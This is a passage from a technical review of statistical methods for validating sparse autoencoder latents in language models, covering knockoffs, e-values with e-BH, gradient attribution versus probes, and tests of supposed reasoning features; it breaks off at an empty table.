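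The type of SAE also matters, because an SAE that keeps the same number of latents active on every token creates an exact redundancy. Neuronpedia's *1-RES-SM* page describes an SAE for layer 1 of Pythia-70M with the same number of latents as the one for layer 3. It uses the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero but doesn't fix the number of active latents. If the layer 3 SAE has the same design, the test avoids this redundancy.

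#### Errors in the covariance matrix

The estimated covariance matrix is invertible because there are more sentences than latents, but with eight sentences per latent, its errors are still considerable. If all 512 latents were uncorrelated and had variance 1, every weighted combination with squared weights summing to 1 would also have variance 1. In a sample of 4,096 sentences, however, the estimated variances of such combinations would range from about 0.42 to 1.83.

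The ridge term reduces this problem but introduces a different error. For example, if two latents have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, s can be at most 0.2 when it is the same for both. Adding a ridge of 0.1 to both variances in the matrix raises the formula's limit to 0.4. The knockoffs then seem more useful, but at that value the correlation between the first latent and the second one's knockoff is only about 0.80, when it should be 0.9. If the first latent determines the label and the second is null, the null latent is more strongly related to the label than its own knockoff is, so a regression with a strong penalty may favour the null latent over its knockoff. The effect is small if the ridge is small compared with the variation that each latent does not share with the others.

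Huang and Janson's conditional knockoffs would have avoided the estimation error. A Gaussian model of 512 latents has about 132,000 means and covariances, far fewer than the 2.1 million entries in the table. But conditional knockoffs would not have corrected the shape of the distribution.

#### How many of the 129 could be false

If null latents beat their Gaussian copies more than half the time, the 11 negative values underestimate the number of false selections. Assuming that all 11 latents are null, the expected number is:

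| How often a null latent beats its knockoff | False selections | Share of the 129 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 9% |
| 60% | about 17 | 13% |
| 75% | 33 | 26% |
| 90% | 99 | 77% |

The last row would require a severe mismatch across most of the table. Poor knockoffs seem unlikely to explain the whole result, because text about films contains many words that reveal its sentiment, and some of the 512 latents surely respond to them. An error rate two or three times the target is much more plausible.

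### Checks that would settle more

Enkhbayar does not report several things that would help readers evaluate different aspects of the list: the values of s, a test of exchangeability, a simulation with known answers, repeated draws of the knockoffs, accuracy on held-out sentences, or a comparison with BH.

The values of s would show how much the knockoffs differed from the originals. If s is the same for every latent, it is at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the smallest variance of any linear combination of the latents whose squared weights sum to 1. When latents are strongly correlated, this eigenvalue may be close to zero, and the limit on s then depends mainly on the ridge. For instance, a ridge of 0.001 would give an s of about 0.002 and a correlation of about 0.998 between each latent and its knockoff.

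With knockoffs that similar, 129 selections would suggest that the knockoffs were invalid. By the approximation used earlier for equally correlated features and a linear response, a latent would need a weight of about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the noise to beat its knockoff 92% of the time, as the originals did here. At s = 0.1, a weight of 0.1 times that standard deviation would be enough.

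The classifier that Blain and colleagues applied to brain images could test exchangeability. The Gaussian knockoffs would very probably fail this test, so simulating how the failure affects feature selection would matter more than the test result.

A simulation with **planted answers**, using the real activations and made-up labels, would provide that. It would measure both the actual FDR and the power, and the results would replace the guessed values in the table of non-null shares. Khera ran a synthetic test with known answers in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, but for a different procedure.

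**Repeated draws** would show which of the 129 latents depend on the luck of a single draw, as they did for the clusters in the Crohn's disease study. *SelectPFN* (2026) notes that methods for combining several draws reduce the variability of using just one. Enkhbayar's code uses fixed random seeds, so it should return the same list each time, but this doesn't show how much the list would change with other seeds.

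The paper also predicts that selected latents should replicate on new data from the same distribution, but FDR control doesn't imply this. If power is 50%, there is on average a 50% chance that a relevant latent won't be selected on the new data, even when every assumption holds.

Held-out accuracy would show whether the selection is useful. A first comparison would need only three logistic regressions tested on new sentences, one each for the 129 selected latents, all 512 latents and the 512 raw activations. If the 129 predicted sentiment as well as all 512, they would at least be an adequate summary. If the other 383 also predicted it well, the claim that they carry no relevant signal would be wrong.

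Comparing the results with BH would show what knockoffs add. The two methods test different hypotheses, so a disagreement between their lists doesn't mean that either is wrong. But we would expect a conditional test to remove the latents that pass BH and fail knockoffs because they are redundant. Examining a few dozen of them would show whether they duplicate selected latents or are relevant latents that knockoffs missed. There are also enough sentences to compute ordinary p-values from a logistic regression on all 512 latents. These p-values can be too small, as Candès and colleagues found with 2.5 observations per feature, although having eight per feature should reduce the problem.

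### What the study demonstrates

The study shows that the full pipeline can run on real SAE latents with a few thousand sentences, and that a conditional test can return a long list even though the latents are redundant. At a 10% target, knockoff+ must select at least ten latents or it returns none. Sentiment suits this method because many words and phrases contribute to sentiment. The 129 to 11 split is good evidence that the regression ranked many of the real latents above their copies for reasons other than chance.

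The test looks for latents related to the human labels of the reviews and does not use Pythia-70M's output. A latent can pass because it is active on "dull", even if the model never uses it for anything related to sentiment. Many latents from an SAE trained on a randomised copy of Pythia-70M might also pass, since random networks still carry information about their input words. Running that comparison would help justify the abstract's aim of separating "real computational patterns" from spurious correlations.

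Enkhbayar notes that a feature can be associated with the task without being causally important, and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) cites the study and makes the same point about methods that control selection errors in general.

Enkhbayar also proposes ways to handle more latents, such as testing groups of latents first, estimating the covariance with the graphical lasso, and screening out "clearly null" latents. Blain and colleagues lost FDR control on strongly correlated data when they used the graphical lasso. Screening is safe if it doesn't use the labels, but otherwise it needs precautions like those in the Crohn's disease study.

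Khera later tested Gaussian knockoffs on 89 latents in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task, and the method selected none of them. This is not a failed replication of the sentiment study, because the model, task and number of candidates were all different.

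## Ablation tests with e-values on GPT-2 small

In Khera's study of GPT-2 small, Gaussian knockoffs selected none of the 89 latents, but Khera's own method selected six. This method uses interventions instead of recorded activations. It tests whether each latent is causally necessary, meaning that the model does worse on the task (again indirect object identification) when the latent is ablated. Khera compared the model's behaviour with and without each latent and turned these paired results into an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against the null hypothesis. Khera then applied e-BH, the counterpart of BH for such measures, at a target FDR of 5%.

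### Evidence as a bet

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. You can think of it as the money a gambler has after starting with 1 and betting against the null at odds that are fair if the null is true. The gambler can't expect to profit in that case, so a large sum is evidence against the null. If the null is true, the chance that the e-value is 20 or more is at most 1/20, because otherwise its average would be above 1.

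*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020), which introduced e-BH, gives the example of a stock trader. If the trader has no skill, each month's payoff per unit invested averages at most 1, whatever happened in earlier months. The product of the monthly payoffs is then an e-value. A p-value would require a model of how the returns vary and depend on one another, but the e-value requires only this limit on the average payoff.

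The same approach applies to ablations. The simplest rule, which may not be the one Khera used, tests the null hypothesis that ablating the latent lowers the model's preference for the correct name no more often than it raises it. Before each prompt, the researcher bets a fraction f of her money that the preference will fall. Her money is multiplied by 1 + f if it falls and by 1 − f if it rises. Under the null, the average factor is at most 1. With a stake of 20%, three drops and one rise would multiply her money by 1.2³ × 0.8 ≈ 1.38. She can change the stake between prompts, as long as she sets it before she sees the result.

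Another researcher could later continue the test on new prompts and multiply the new e-value by the earlier one. P-values are much harder to combine, especially if the first result influenced the decision to run the second study.

### Why the researcher can look early

A p-value is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If a researcher instead computes one after each of ten equal batches and stops as soon as it is below 0.05, her chance of a false positive is about 19%.

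With an e-process, she can check her money after every prompt. Suppose she stops as soon as she has at least 20. Under the null, choosing when to leave doesn't make a fair game profitable, so she still leaves with at most 1 on average. Since she has at least 20 whenever she reaches her goal, the probability that she reaches it is at most 1/20, however long she is willing to play. This result is known as Ville's inequality.

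Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* that when many latents are tested at once, the decision to stop one latent's bets may depend on the results for another. Suppose latents A and B are near-duplicates, and the researcher has already run A on 500 prompts. If A did badly on prompts 101 to 150, she can guess that B will too, and stop B's bets at prompt 100. B's money may then average more than 1 even if B is null. She can avoid this by drawing prompts independently and testing all the latents on each prompt before moving on to the next, because earlier results then carry no information about the next prompt.

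With that precaution, she can also stop testing unpromising latents early and use the saved runs on better candidates. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, a 2022 survey, notes that e-BH keeps its guarantee in a related problem, where earlier results determine which hypothesis gets the next observation.

### The e-BH rule and its proof

For K candidates and a target false discovery rate of q, e-BH sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(qk), and selects the top k candidates. This is the same as applying BH to the reciprocals of the e-values.

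With 89 candidates and a target of 5%, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 89/0.05 = 1,780. Two discoveries need at least 890 each, and six need about 297. Six latents with e-values of 400 would therefore pass together, although none of them could pass alone. Because the rule selected exactly six of Khera's latents, the sixth-largest e-value must have been at least about 297 and the seventh-largest below 1,780/7, or about 254.

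The proof that e-BH controls the FDR takes only a few lines:

1. Let R be the number of latents selected. Each selected null latent adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion.
2. A latent is selected only if its e-value e is at least K/(qR). Rearranging gives 1/R ≤ qe/K, so a selected null latent adds at most qe/K.
3. A null latent that isn't selected adds nothing, which is also at most qe/K.
4. The average of e is at most 1 for every null latent, so each adds at most q/K on average. With K₀ null latents, the FDR is at most q × K₀/K.

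None of these steps depends on how the e-values are related to one another. The proof for BH needed the p-value in question to be independent of the others, because R had to cancel after averaging. Here R disappears in step 2, before any averaging. The guarantee therefore holds even when SAE latents that are active on the same words have correlated e-values.

The number of prompts needed to reach these thresholds depends on how consistently the ablation hurts the model. For the simple betting rule, with the best fixed stake, the typical numbers are:

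| Prompts on which ablation lowers the preference | Best stake | Prompts to reach 297 | Prompts to reach 1,780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 1,140 | 1,490 |
| 60% | 20% | 280 | 370 |
| 75% | 50% | 44 | 57 |
| 90% | 80% | 15 | 20 |

A real researcher doesn't know the best stake and has to learn it as she goes, so she would need somewhat more.

This flexibility requires more prompts. In the 60% row, an ordinary sign test on a fixed number of prompts would typically reach BH's threshold for six discoveries after about 180 prompts, and Benjamini-Yekutieli's after about 260. The bet takes 280, about half again as many as BH but only slightly more than Benjamini-Yekutieli, the version of BH that is also valid under any dependence. Wang and Ramdas likewise expect p-values to give more power when their assumptions hold.

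Plain e-BH is also no longer the strongest rule available. *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies "closed" versions of e-BH, some of which always select at least as many hypotheses from the same e-values at the same FDR level. Applied to Khera's e-values, such a rule would select the same six latents and possibly others.

### The six latents

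Khera also tested the method on a synthetic task in which the relevant features were known. At a target of 5%, it made no false discoveries with any of ten random seeds. The proof already guarantees control if the e-values are valid, so the test mainly checks the implementation. Ten runs without a false discovery would be weak evidence on their own, because they are compatible with a chance of up to 26% that a run contains one.

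An FDR of zero is also consistent with a method that is stricter than its target requires. Under the proof, a null latent's e-value can reach 297 with a probability of at most 1/297, or 0.34%. With a stake of 20% and a fixed sample of 300 prompts, a latent whose ablation is equally likely to help or hurt would end with an e-value that high only about 0.03% of the time. Checking the e-value repeatedly, instead of only at the end, would bring the probability closer to the limit.

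On the synthetic task, the method recovered features in proportion to the size of their causal effects. It will therefore often miss features with weak effects, so some of the 83 latents it didn't select on the real task may still be necessary.

The guarantee covers only the 89 candidates, and only if Khera chose them without using the prompts that later produced their e-values. For example, a researcher who ranks latents by gradient attribution, which estimates a latent's effect without ablating it, should use separate prompts for the ranking. Otherwise she may select latents that only happened to matter on the test prompts, and their e-values will be too high.

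Testing a whole dictionary would take few extra prompts. With the 24,576 latents of the earlier audit, six discoveries would need e-values of about 82,000 each. But an e-value grows exponentially with the number of prompts when its bets are winning, so a latent in the 60% row would need about 560 prompts instead of 280. The main obstacle is the number of runs, which would rise from about 25,000 to nearly 14 million.

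According to Khera, five of the six selected latents have published interpretations that directly match the structure of the task. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence if many of the other 83 candidates also match. If half of all the candidates had matching interpretations, six latents picked at random would include at least five matches about one time in ten. Counting the matches among the unselected latents would show whether the selected ones match more often. A matching description can also mislead, as the description of the "cryptographic keys" latent did in the audit.

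### Why knockoffs selected nothing

If Khera ran knockoff+ at the same 5% level, the procedure had to select at least 20 latents or none, so the contrast between ablation's six selections and knockoff+'s none is weaker evidence for ablation than it looks.

Suppose that exactly six of the 89 latents mattered, and that perfect knockoffs gave those six the largest W's. To reach 20 selections, the next 14 latents in order of |W| would all need positive W's. These latents are null, so the signs of their W's are fair coin flips, and the chance that all 14 are positive is 1 in 2¹⁴, or about 1 in 16,000. Even with perfect knockoffs, the procedure would have returned an empty list almost every time.

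The chance that knockoff+ selects anything depends strongly on the target false discovery rate. At a 10% target, it must select at least ten latents, so four null latents would have to come up positive along with the six relevant ones, which happens about 6% of the time. At 20% it needs only five, so the six relevant latents would be enough. Rerunning knockoffs at 20% would be a simple way to test whether this minimum explains the earlier result.

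It may not have been the only cause. The table has only 89 latents, so many could be conditionally non-null because they act as proxies for missing ones. If 30 or 40 were non-null, a minimum of 20 would be achievable, and an empty list would suggest weak effects, strong correlations or poor knockoffs.

The methods also differ in their null hypotheses, since knockoffs test the conditional null and Khera's method tests whether the model depends on the latent. A latent with an exact copy is conditionally null even if ablating it hurts the model. Ablation may also have no effect on a latent that is conditionally non-null because it stands in for a variable missing from the table. The two methods could therefore select different latents from the same model even if neither made any errors.

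The two methods also use different amounts of information. On 300 prompts, knockoffs need 300 runs of the model. Ablating each of 89 latents on the same prompts takes another 26,700 runs, each of which allows a direct comparison with the unablated model on the same prompt. We expect ablation to find effects that a regression on 300 rows misses.

So the result doesn't show that e-values are a better statistical method than knockoffs. A fairer comparison would apply BH or Benjamini-Yekutieli to p-values from the same ablations, because then only the statistical method would differ.

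Knockoffs can also be used without the minimum. *Improving the adjusted Benjamini-Hochberg method using e-values in knockoff-assisted variable selection* (Biswas and Ramdas, 2026) uses fixed-X knockoffs in linear regression. The method computes two independent estimates of each coefficient from the features and their copies. It converts one estimate to an e-value and the other to a p-value, then runs BH on the p-values divided by the e-values. In the paper's simulations, this did better than the knockoff filter when the target FDR was low and the signals were few and weak. Those conditions may well hold in Khera's setting, although a linear model with Gaussian noise would be a strong assumption for a language model's behaviour.

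### Turning knockoff selections into e-values

E-values can also make knockoff results depend less on a single random draw while guaranteeing FDR control. The selection frequencies in the Crohn's disease studies lacked that guarantee. An earlier method kept the features selected in a large enough share of the draws, which bounds the expected number of false discoveries but not the FDR.

*Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) cites a proof that every procedure with FDR control can be written as e-BH applied to some set of e-values. For knockoffs, Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, found a simple formula. Let p be the number of features, and let N be the number whose W is at or below minus the threshold. Every selected feature receives the score

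e = p/(1 + N)

and every other feature receives zero. Applying e-BH to these scores at the same target returns exactly the knockoff+ list. In the Pythia-70M study, p was 512 and N almost certainly 11, so each of the 129 selected latents has a score of 512/12 = 42.7. With 129 selections at a 10% target, e-BH requires 512/(0.1 × 129) = 39.7, so all of them pass.

A single null feature's score may average more than 1, so these scores aren't strictly e-values. But the proof of e-BH only requires the null features' scores to sum to at most p on average. Their sum is p × V/(1 + N), where V is the number of null features selected, and the proof for knockoff+ showed that V/(1 + N) averages at most 1.

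The limit on the sum still holds after averaging, so a researcher can draw the knockoffs many times, average each feature's scores, and apply e-BH once to the averages. The FDR stays at or below the target if the knockoffs are valid. With enough draws, the result hardly depends on the random numbers. In Ren and Barber's experiments, the lists of selected features varied far less than those from single draws, and power was about the same.

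Using the same level within each draw as for the final e-BH step can leave e-BH with no selections, even when many latents are selected in every draw. Suppose that every draw on the 512 latents selects 129 at the 10% level with N = 11. The same 100 latents are selected every time, and another 58 are each selected in half the draws. The average e-values are 42.7 for the first group and 21.3 for the second. At a 10% target, e-BH requires e-values of at least 51.2 to select 100 latents and at least 32.4 to select all 158, so it selects none.

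Ren and Barber allow the level within each draw to differ from the final target. If each draw used 5% instead and selected 85 latents with N = 3, each selected latent would score 512/4 = 128 in that draw. Suppose 70 latents are selected in every draw and 30 in half of them. The 30 would average 64, above the 51.2 needed for 100 selections, so all 100 latents would pass. A stricter level within each draw can therefore allow latents to pass even if only some draws select them.

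Averaging doesn't repair invalid knockoffs, add information about strongly correlated features, or remove the minimum number of selections. No score can exceed p, because N is at least zero. With Khera's 89 latents, the highest possible average is therefore 89, and e-BH at 5% would still need at least 1,780/89 = 20 selections.

### Measuring the size of an effect

With enough prompts, e-BH can select latents that hardly matter, just as BH can. An interval for the effect size that also stays valid whenever testing stops would help separate large effects from tiny ones.

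*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides such intervals for experiments that intervene on a network. The researcher first specifies a score between 0 and 1, a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, then estimates the average score over both distributions. In activation patching, for example, the score can be the share of the model's normal behaviour that the patch restores on a corrupted prompt.

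The intervals form a confidence sequence, which means that with 95% probability the intervals at every sample size all contain the true average. After 1,000 runs, an interval for a sample size fixed in advance extends 0.043 on either side of the estimate, while an interval from the simplest form of confidence sequence extends 0.095. Narrowing the second interval to 0.043 would take nearly six times as many runs.

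Betting reduces the number of runs needed. For each possible value m of the average, the researcher bets against m being correct. The interval contains every m for which her money hasn't yet reached 20. When the scores vary little, wrong values drop out quickly, and in Asiaee's experiments betting reduced the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30.

The method also lets the researcher look for failures without biasing the estimate. She might draw half of the interventions from the original distribution and half from those that seem most likely to expose a failure. She then weights each result by the intervention's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the mixture, so no weight can exceed 2. Asiaee tested the method on simplified models of a handwritten-digit classifier and on proposed circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where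 a circuit is a set of components thought to perform a task. Some apparent differences between methods were not statistically supported, and the results depended on the chosen distribution of interventions. Similarly, an ablation result applies only to the prompts and replacement values the researcher used.

### When the search suggests its own hypotheses

Khera's 89 candidates were a fixed list, but exploratory work often produces new hypotheses as it proceeds. Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026). They tested claims about a model's outputs, such as how often it draws an orange cat when asked for a cat in a kitchen, rather than claims about its latents. A language model proposed the claims and gathered evidence from the target model. Without a correction, the existing methods they tried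 had FDRs between 0.4 and 0.95.

Madras and colleagues then had each method use half of its queries to propose claims and the other half to test them on fresh outputs. They converted the resulting p-values into e-values and applied e-BH with a target of 10%. The FDR fell to around the target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same total number of queries. Part of this loss probably comes from searching with half as many queries rather than from e-BH itself. The conversion also discards evidence. With one common setting of their formula, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of only 5.

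Another drawback is that the researcher must fix the number of hypotheses in advance. If she allows for 200 but tests only 50, she needs e-values four times as large as if she had fixed the number at 50. She can't use the final count instead, because she could stop at a lucky moment. Suppose all her hypotheses are null and their e-values are independent, with the k-th equal to 10k with probability 1/(10k) and zero otherwise. After k hypotheses, a single discovery at a 10% target needs an e-value of at least 10k. If she stops at the first nonzero e-value, she has a 41% chance of a false discovery within 100 hypotheses.

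Madras and colleagues propose DISCO, a procedure that uses the number of hypotheses actually tested but restricts the information available to the search. The part of the system that chooses the next hypothesis receives each e-value only as one of a few preset ranges. Testing of a hypothesis ends permanently once its e-value reaches a preset maximum or it has had its allotted number of rounds. These restrictions limit how much chance results can affect the search, and DISCO can apply e-BH at a lower level to account for the remaining effect. On average across all their tasks, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee and kept the FDR below 10%.

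## Whether a statistically selected feature changes the model's output

Khera ablated every candidate latent, whereas the BH and knockoff screens used only recorded activations. Researchers often steer or ablate a latent selected by such a screen, hoping that a feature associated with a behaviour also controls it. Guo, Li and Chen tested how often it does. Their response variable was the model's own output, so a mismatch between human labels and the model can't explain the gap they found between association and control.

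### The design and the importance test

Guo and colleagues used one public SAE for each of four language models: GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms, adding numbers and identifying indirect objects. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and used another 1,755 prompts to measure the effects of interventions. The response variable was the log-probability of the right answer, scaled to a standard deviation of 1 within each task.

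They selected latents with a method called FDFI, which scores features that are correlated with one another:

1. Average each latent over the tokens of a prompt, and keep those that are active on a suitable share of prompts. This left between 329 and 679 latents per model.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts the response from all of these latents.
3. Convert the correlated latents into the same number of uncorrelated coordinates, and measure how much each coordinate contributes to the prediction.
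4. Return the importance of the coordinates to the latents. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the latents and L is its square root, latent j receives L²ⱼₖ times the importance of coordinate k, summed over all k.
5. Divide each latent's importance by its standard error, compute a one-sided p-value, and apply BH at 5% within each task.

As an example of the fourth step, suppose latents A and B have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the response is exactly A. The diagonal entries of L are 0.894 and the others are 0.447. The two coordinates have importance 0.8 and 0.2, so A receives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and B receives 0.32. As the correlation approaches 1, both shares approach half.

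B is conditionally null, but this test counts it as a true discovery. The method therefore avoids a problem with knockoffs, which may select none of a group of near-copies. However, it may select a latent only because that latent is correlated with another. BH selected 799 latent-task pairs across the four models.

### The "Turkish" example

Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The test selected 39 latents for the task of naming a country's language. Ablating the top-ranked latent changed the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd altered the activations a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been making the correct answer less likely.

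The same two latents behaved similarly on prompts about Lebanon and Italy. Ablating the first changed the probability of the right answer by about 0.0001, and ablating the second raised it by 0.014 for Lebanon and 0.007 for Italy.

Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results. They required a case in which latents chosen by gradients had a larger effect than those chosen by the importance test, and only one combination of model and task qualified. The example shows that the two rankings can disagree, but not how often.

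### Why recorded activations can't settle the question

Imagine a graph with the activation of latent A on the horizontal axis and that of latent B on the vertical axis. If the two are always equal, every prompt lies on the diagonal. Ablating A moves a prompt horizontally, off the diagonal, to a place where no prompt has ever been. The table shows three ways in which the output could depend on the latents, for a prompt on which both have the value 2:

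| Output | Before ablation | After setting A to 0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2B − A | 2 | 4 | +2 |

All three rules give the same output on every prompt, so no correlation, p-value or knockoff statistic computed from the recorded data can distinguish between them, even with unlimited prompts. But ablating A lowers the output under one rule, raises it under another and does nothing under the third.

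Guo and colleagues prove this in general. If the average change an intervention makes to the activations is not a linear combination of the differences between observed activation vectors, then for any chosen effect, some response function fits the data perfectly and gives the intervention that effect.

In their evaluation, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering vector lay outside the dimensions covered by differences in activations. This is partly because they compared prompts in small groups. Each group contained only prompts with the same task, answer and length, so that these factors would not confound the comparison. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the differences within a group covered at most ten dimensions. On varied text, activations could cover every dimension, and the theorem would then no longer rule out an answer. But the data would still contain little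 information about directions in which activations hardly vary, which also weakens knockoffs.

A researcher who has the network can look beyond the recorded data. The gradient of the output tells her how much it would change if she changed each activation slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for a prompt. Guo and colleagues define the attribution of an intervention as

α = the average over prompts of (change in activations) · (gradient)

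where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Because the gradient covers all the activations, one pass per prompt is enough for every latent in the SAE.

### Three sources of the gap

To compare association with attribution on the same scale, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each selected latent. The probe is a straight line that predicts the output from how far the activations at the last token point in the latent's direction. If β is its slope, the probe implies that an intervention changes the output by ρ, which is β times the average change in that quantity. The gap between the two predictions has exactly three parts:

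ρ − α = s + c − e

Each part can be seen on its own in a small example:

| Part | Source of the gap | Example | ρ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, the Stein residual | The slope across prompts differs from the average local slope | Output x³, with x = −1 or 1; add 1 to x | 1 | 3 |
| c, the omitted-variable term | Other activations usually change along with the latent, but the intervention leaves them alone | Output B, with A = B; add 1 to A | 1 | 0 |
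| e, the edit-gradient covariance | The intervention makes larger changes on prompts where the model is more (or less) sensitive | Output x²/4, with x = 0 or 2; set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the first example, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The second example is the twin latents case. In the third, multiplying the line's slope of 0.5 by the average change in x, −1, gives −0.5. The gradient is 0 where x is already 0, and 1 where x has to fall by 2. Multiplying each gradient by its change in x gives 0 and −2, which average to −1.

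The third example also shows a limit of attribution. Setting x to 0 changes the output by 0 on one prompt and by −1 on the other, an average effect of −0.5. The probe happens to be right, but the gradient is wrong by a factor of two because it describes small changes and this one is large. Attribution therefore needs checking against real interventions too.

For the latents that passed the importance test, the attribution of a steering vector was a median of 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's slope, depending on the model. The first two parts of the gap were both large, and the third is zero because steering makes the same change on every prompt. Noise from fitting slopes to so few prompts could make them look too steep, but none of 20,000 simulations in which the true slope equalled the attribution gave a median ratio as low as in the real data. The simulated median was typically between 7% and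 23%.

### How well gradients predicted real interventions

Guo and colleagues ablated the selected latents one at a time and compared the actual change in the output with both predictions. The first two columns of numbers count only ablations that had some effect:

| Model | Gradient: right sign | Probe: right sign | Gradient: correlation with effect | Probe: correlation with effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
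| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probes did worse than chance because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probes used only the last token, and many latents are never active there. The probe for such a latent predicts that ablating it does nothing, even if the latent matters at an earlier token.

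Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to averages over all tokens, which almost removed this blind spot. The sign from the new probes still differed from the sign of the attribution for about 16% of latents in Llama and for 34% to 54% in the other three models. A reasonable probe therefore predicts the direction of an ablation's effect fairly well in Llama and not much better than chance in the others, which is still much worse than the gradient does.

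Gradients also predicted the effects of moderate steering well, even though a gradient measures only the effect of a tiny step. When the added vector was as long as the latent's largest contribution on the evaluation prompts, the gradient had the right sign for about 95% to 98% of the selected latents. At five times that length, its prediction was off by more than half for about 65% to 74% of them.

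### Choosing latents to ablate

Guo and colleagues also asked which selection rule finds the latents with the largest effects. For 28 combinations of model and task, each rule chose a set of up to ten latents. They then ablated each set on prompts that had played no part in the attribution-based choice. The table compares attribution with five other rules, in standard deviations of the log-probability:

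| Other rule | Average advantage of attribution | Combinations in which attribution had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.95 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in group means | 0.72 | 24 of 28 |
| Slope of the probe | 1.06 | 28 of 28 |
| Importance test | 0.49 | 23 of 28 |

The advantage over the importance test is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 1.44 when the resampling includes the choice of tasks, and on Gemma-2-2B the importance test did better on average. The advantage over the difference in group means is also no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five comparisons.

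Part of the advantage may come from how Guo and colleagues built the sets. They chose the attribution set to maximise its total predicted effect, which favours latents that push the output in the same direction. They chose the other sets without regard to direction, so the effects of those latents could cancel out. Repeating the comparison with sets whose latents all push the same way would show how much of the advantage comes from this difference.

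The importance test's ranking of the latents was a poor guide to their effects. Each latent's steering response per unit of change was measured at a displacement equal to its largest activation. The test ranked the latent with the strongest response first in only three of the 28 combinations, and random choice would do so in about 3.3 on average. Attribution did so in 16, although it had the advantage of using the same prompts as the steering runs.

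### "Reasoning" features that respond to single words

A selected latent can also have the wrong description, as the "cryptographic keys" latent did. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested latents that seem to detect reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they compared the activations of SAE latents on step-by-step solutions and on ordinary web text, and kept the 100 latents with the largest Cohen's d.

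In the 14 main combinations, the average d of the top 100 latents was between 0.68 and 1.04. With about 1,000 texts in each group, that gives a t of roughly 15 to 23, so a typical latent on these lists would easily pass a Bonferroni-corrected test. The association is real, but step-by-step solutions also contain words such as "wait" and "let", and a latent that responds only to those words would pass just as easily.

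Ma and colleagues therefore inserted a few of each latent's most activating words into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active, counting effects as small as d = 0.2. Each latent was also tested at least six times, because the researchers tried several ways of inserting words and counted the strongest result without correcting for the number of tries. Counting only large effects (d of at least 0.8) still gives 23% to 66% in the main combinations.

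They examined 248 of the remaining latents using the language model Gemini 3 Pro. The model proposed what each latent might be detecting, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the latent and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. It had up to ten rounds per latent. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

The standard is strict because a latent that classifies most text correctly can still fail on adversarial examples. Running the same procedure on latents for a simple, well-understood concept would show whether any latent can pass. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model may spread reasoning over many latents, so that no single latent would track it.

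They offer a reason why SAEs might favour such cues. Suppose that half of the signal for reasoning lies in one direction, such as the presence of "wait", and the other half is spread evenly over 100 directions that vary with the wording. If the cue has a strength of 1, each of the other directions has a standard deviation of 0.1. A sparsity penalty that moves every value 0.3 closer to zero, and sets values already within 0.3 of zero to zero, leaves the cue at 0.7 but removes each of the others 99.7% of the time. This is a simplified model of how an SAE encodes activations, so it makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it.

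They finally steered Gemma-3-12B with each of the top three latents from one layer, at twice the latent's maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The fall to 13.6% is large, although the abstract calls the changes minimal and the summary for the ICML 2026 version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describes little effect on benchmark performance. Random guessing would score about 25%, well above 13.6%, so steering probably damaged the model's ability to give a usable answer at all. A large change in the output doesn't show that a latent represents what its label describes.

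### Latents that match a direction but never activate

Researchers sometimes identify a latent by its direction instead of its activations, choosing the latent whose direction is closest to the one that represents a known concept. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) checked this method on a tiny network that compresses 32 input variables into eight numbers. The network represented 22 of the variables well and dropped the rest.

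Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the eight numbers and matched each variable to a latent by cosine similarity, ignoring its sign. A match of at least 0.90 counted as recovery. Bal called a match causally inert if the latent was never active when its variable was present alone, because ablating it then changes nothing. The last row gives a first test on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, with a lower bar of 0.50:

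| SAE | Recovered | Inert among the recovered |
|---|---|---|
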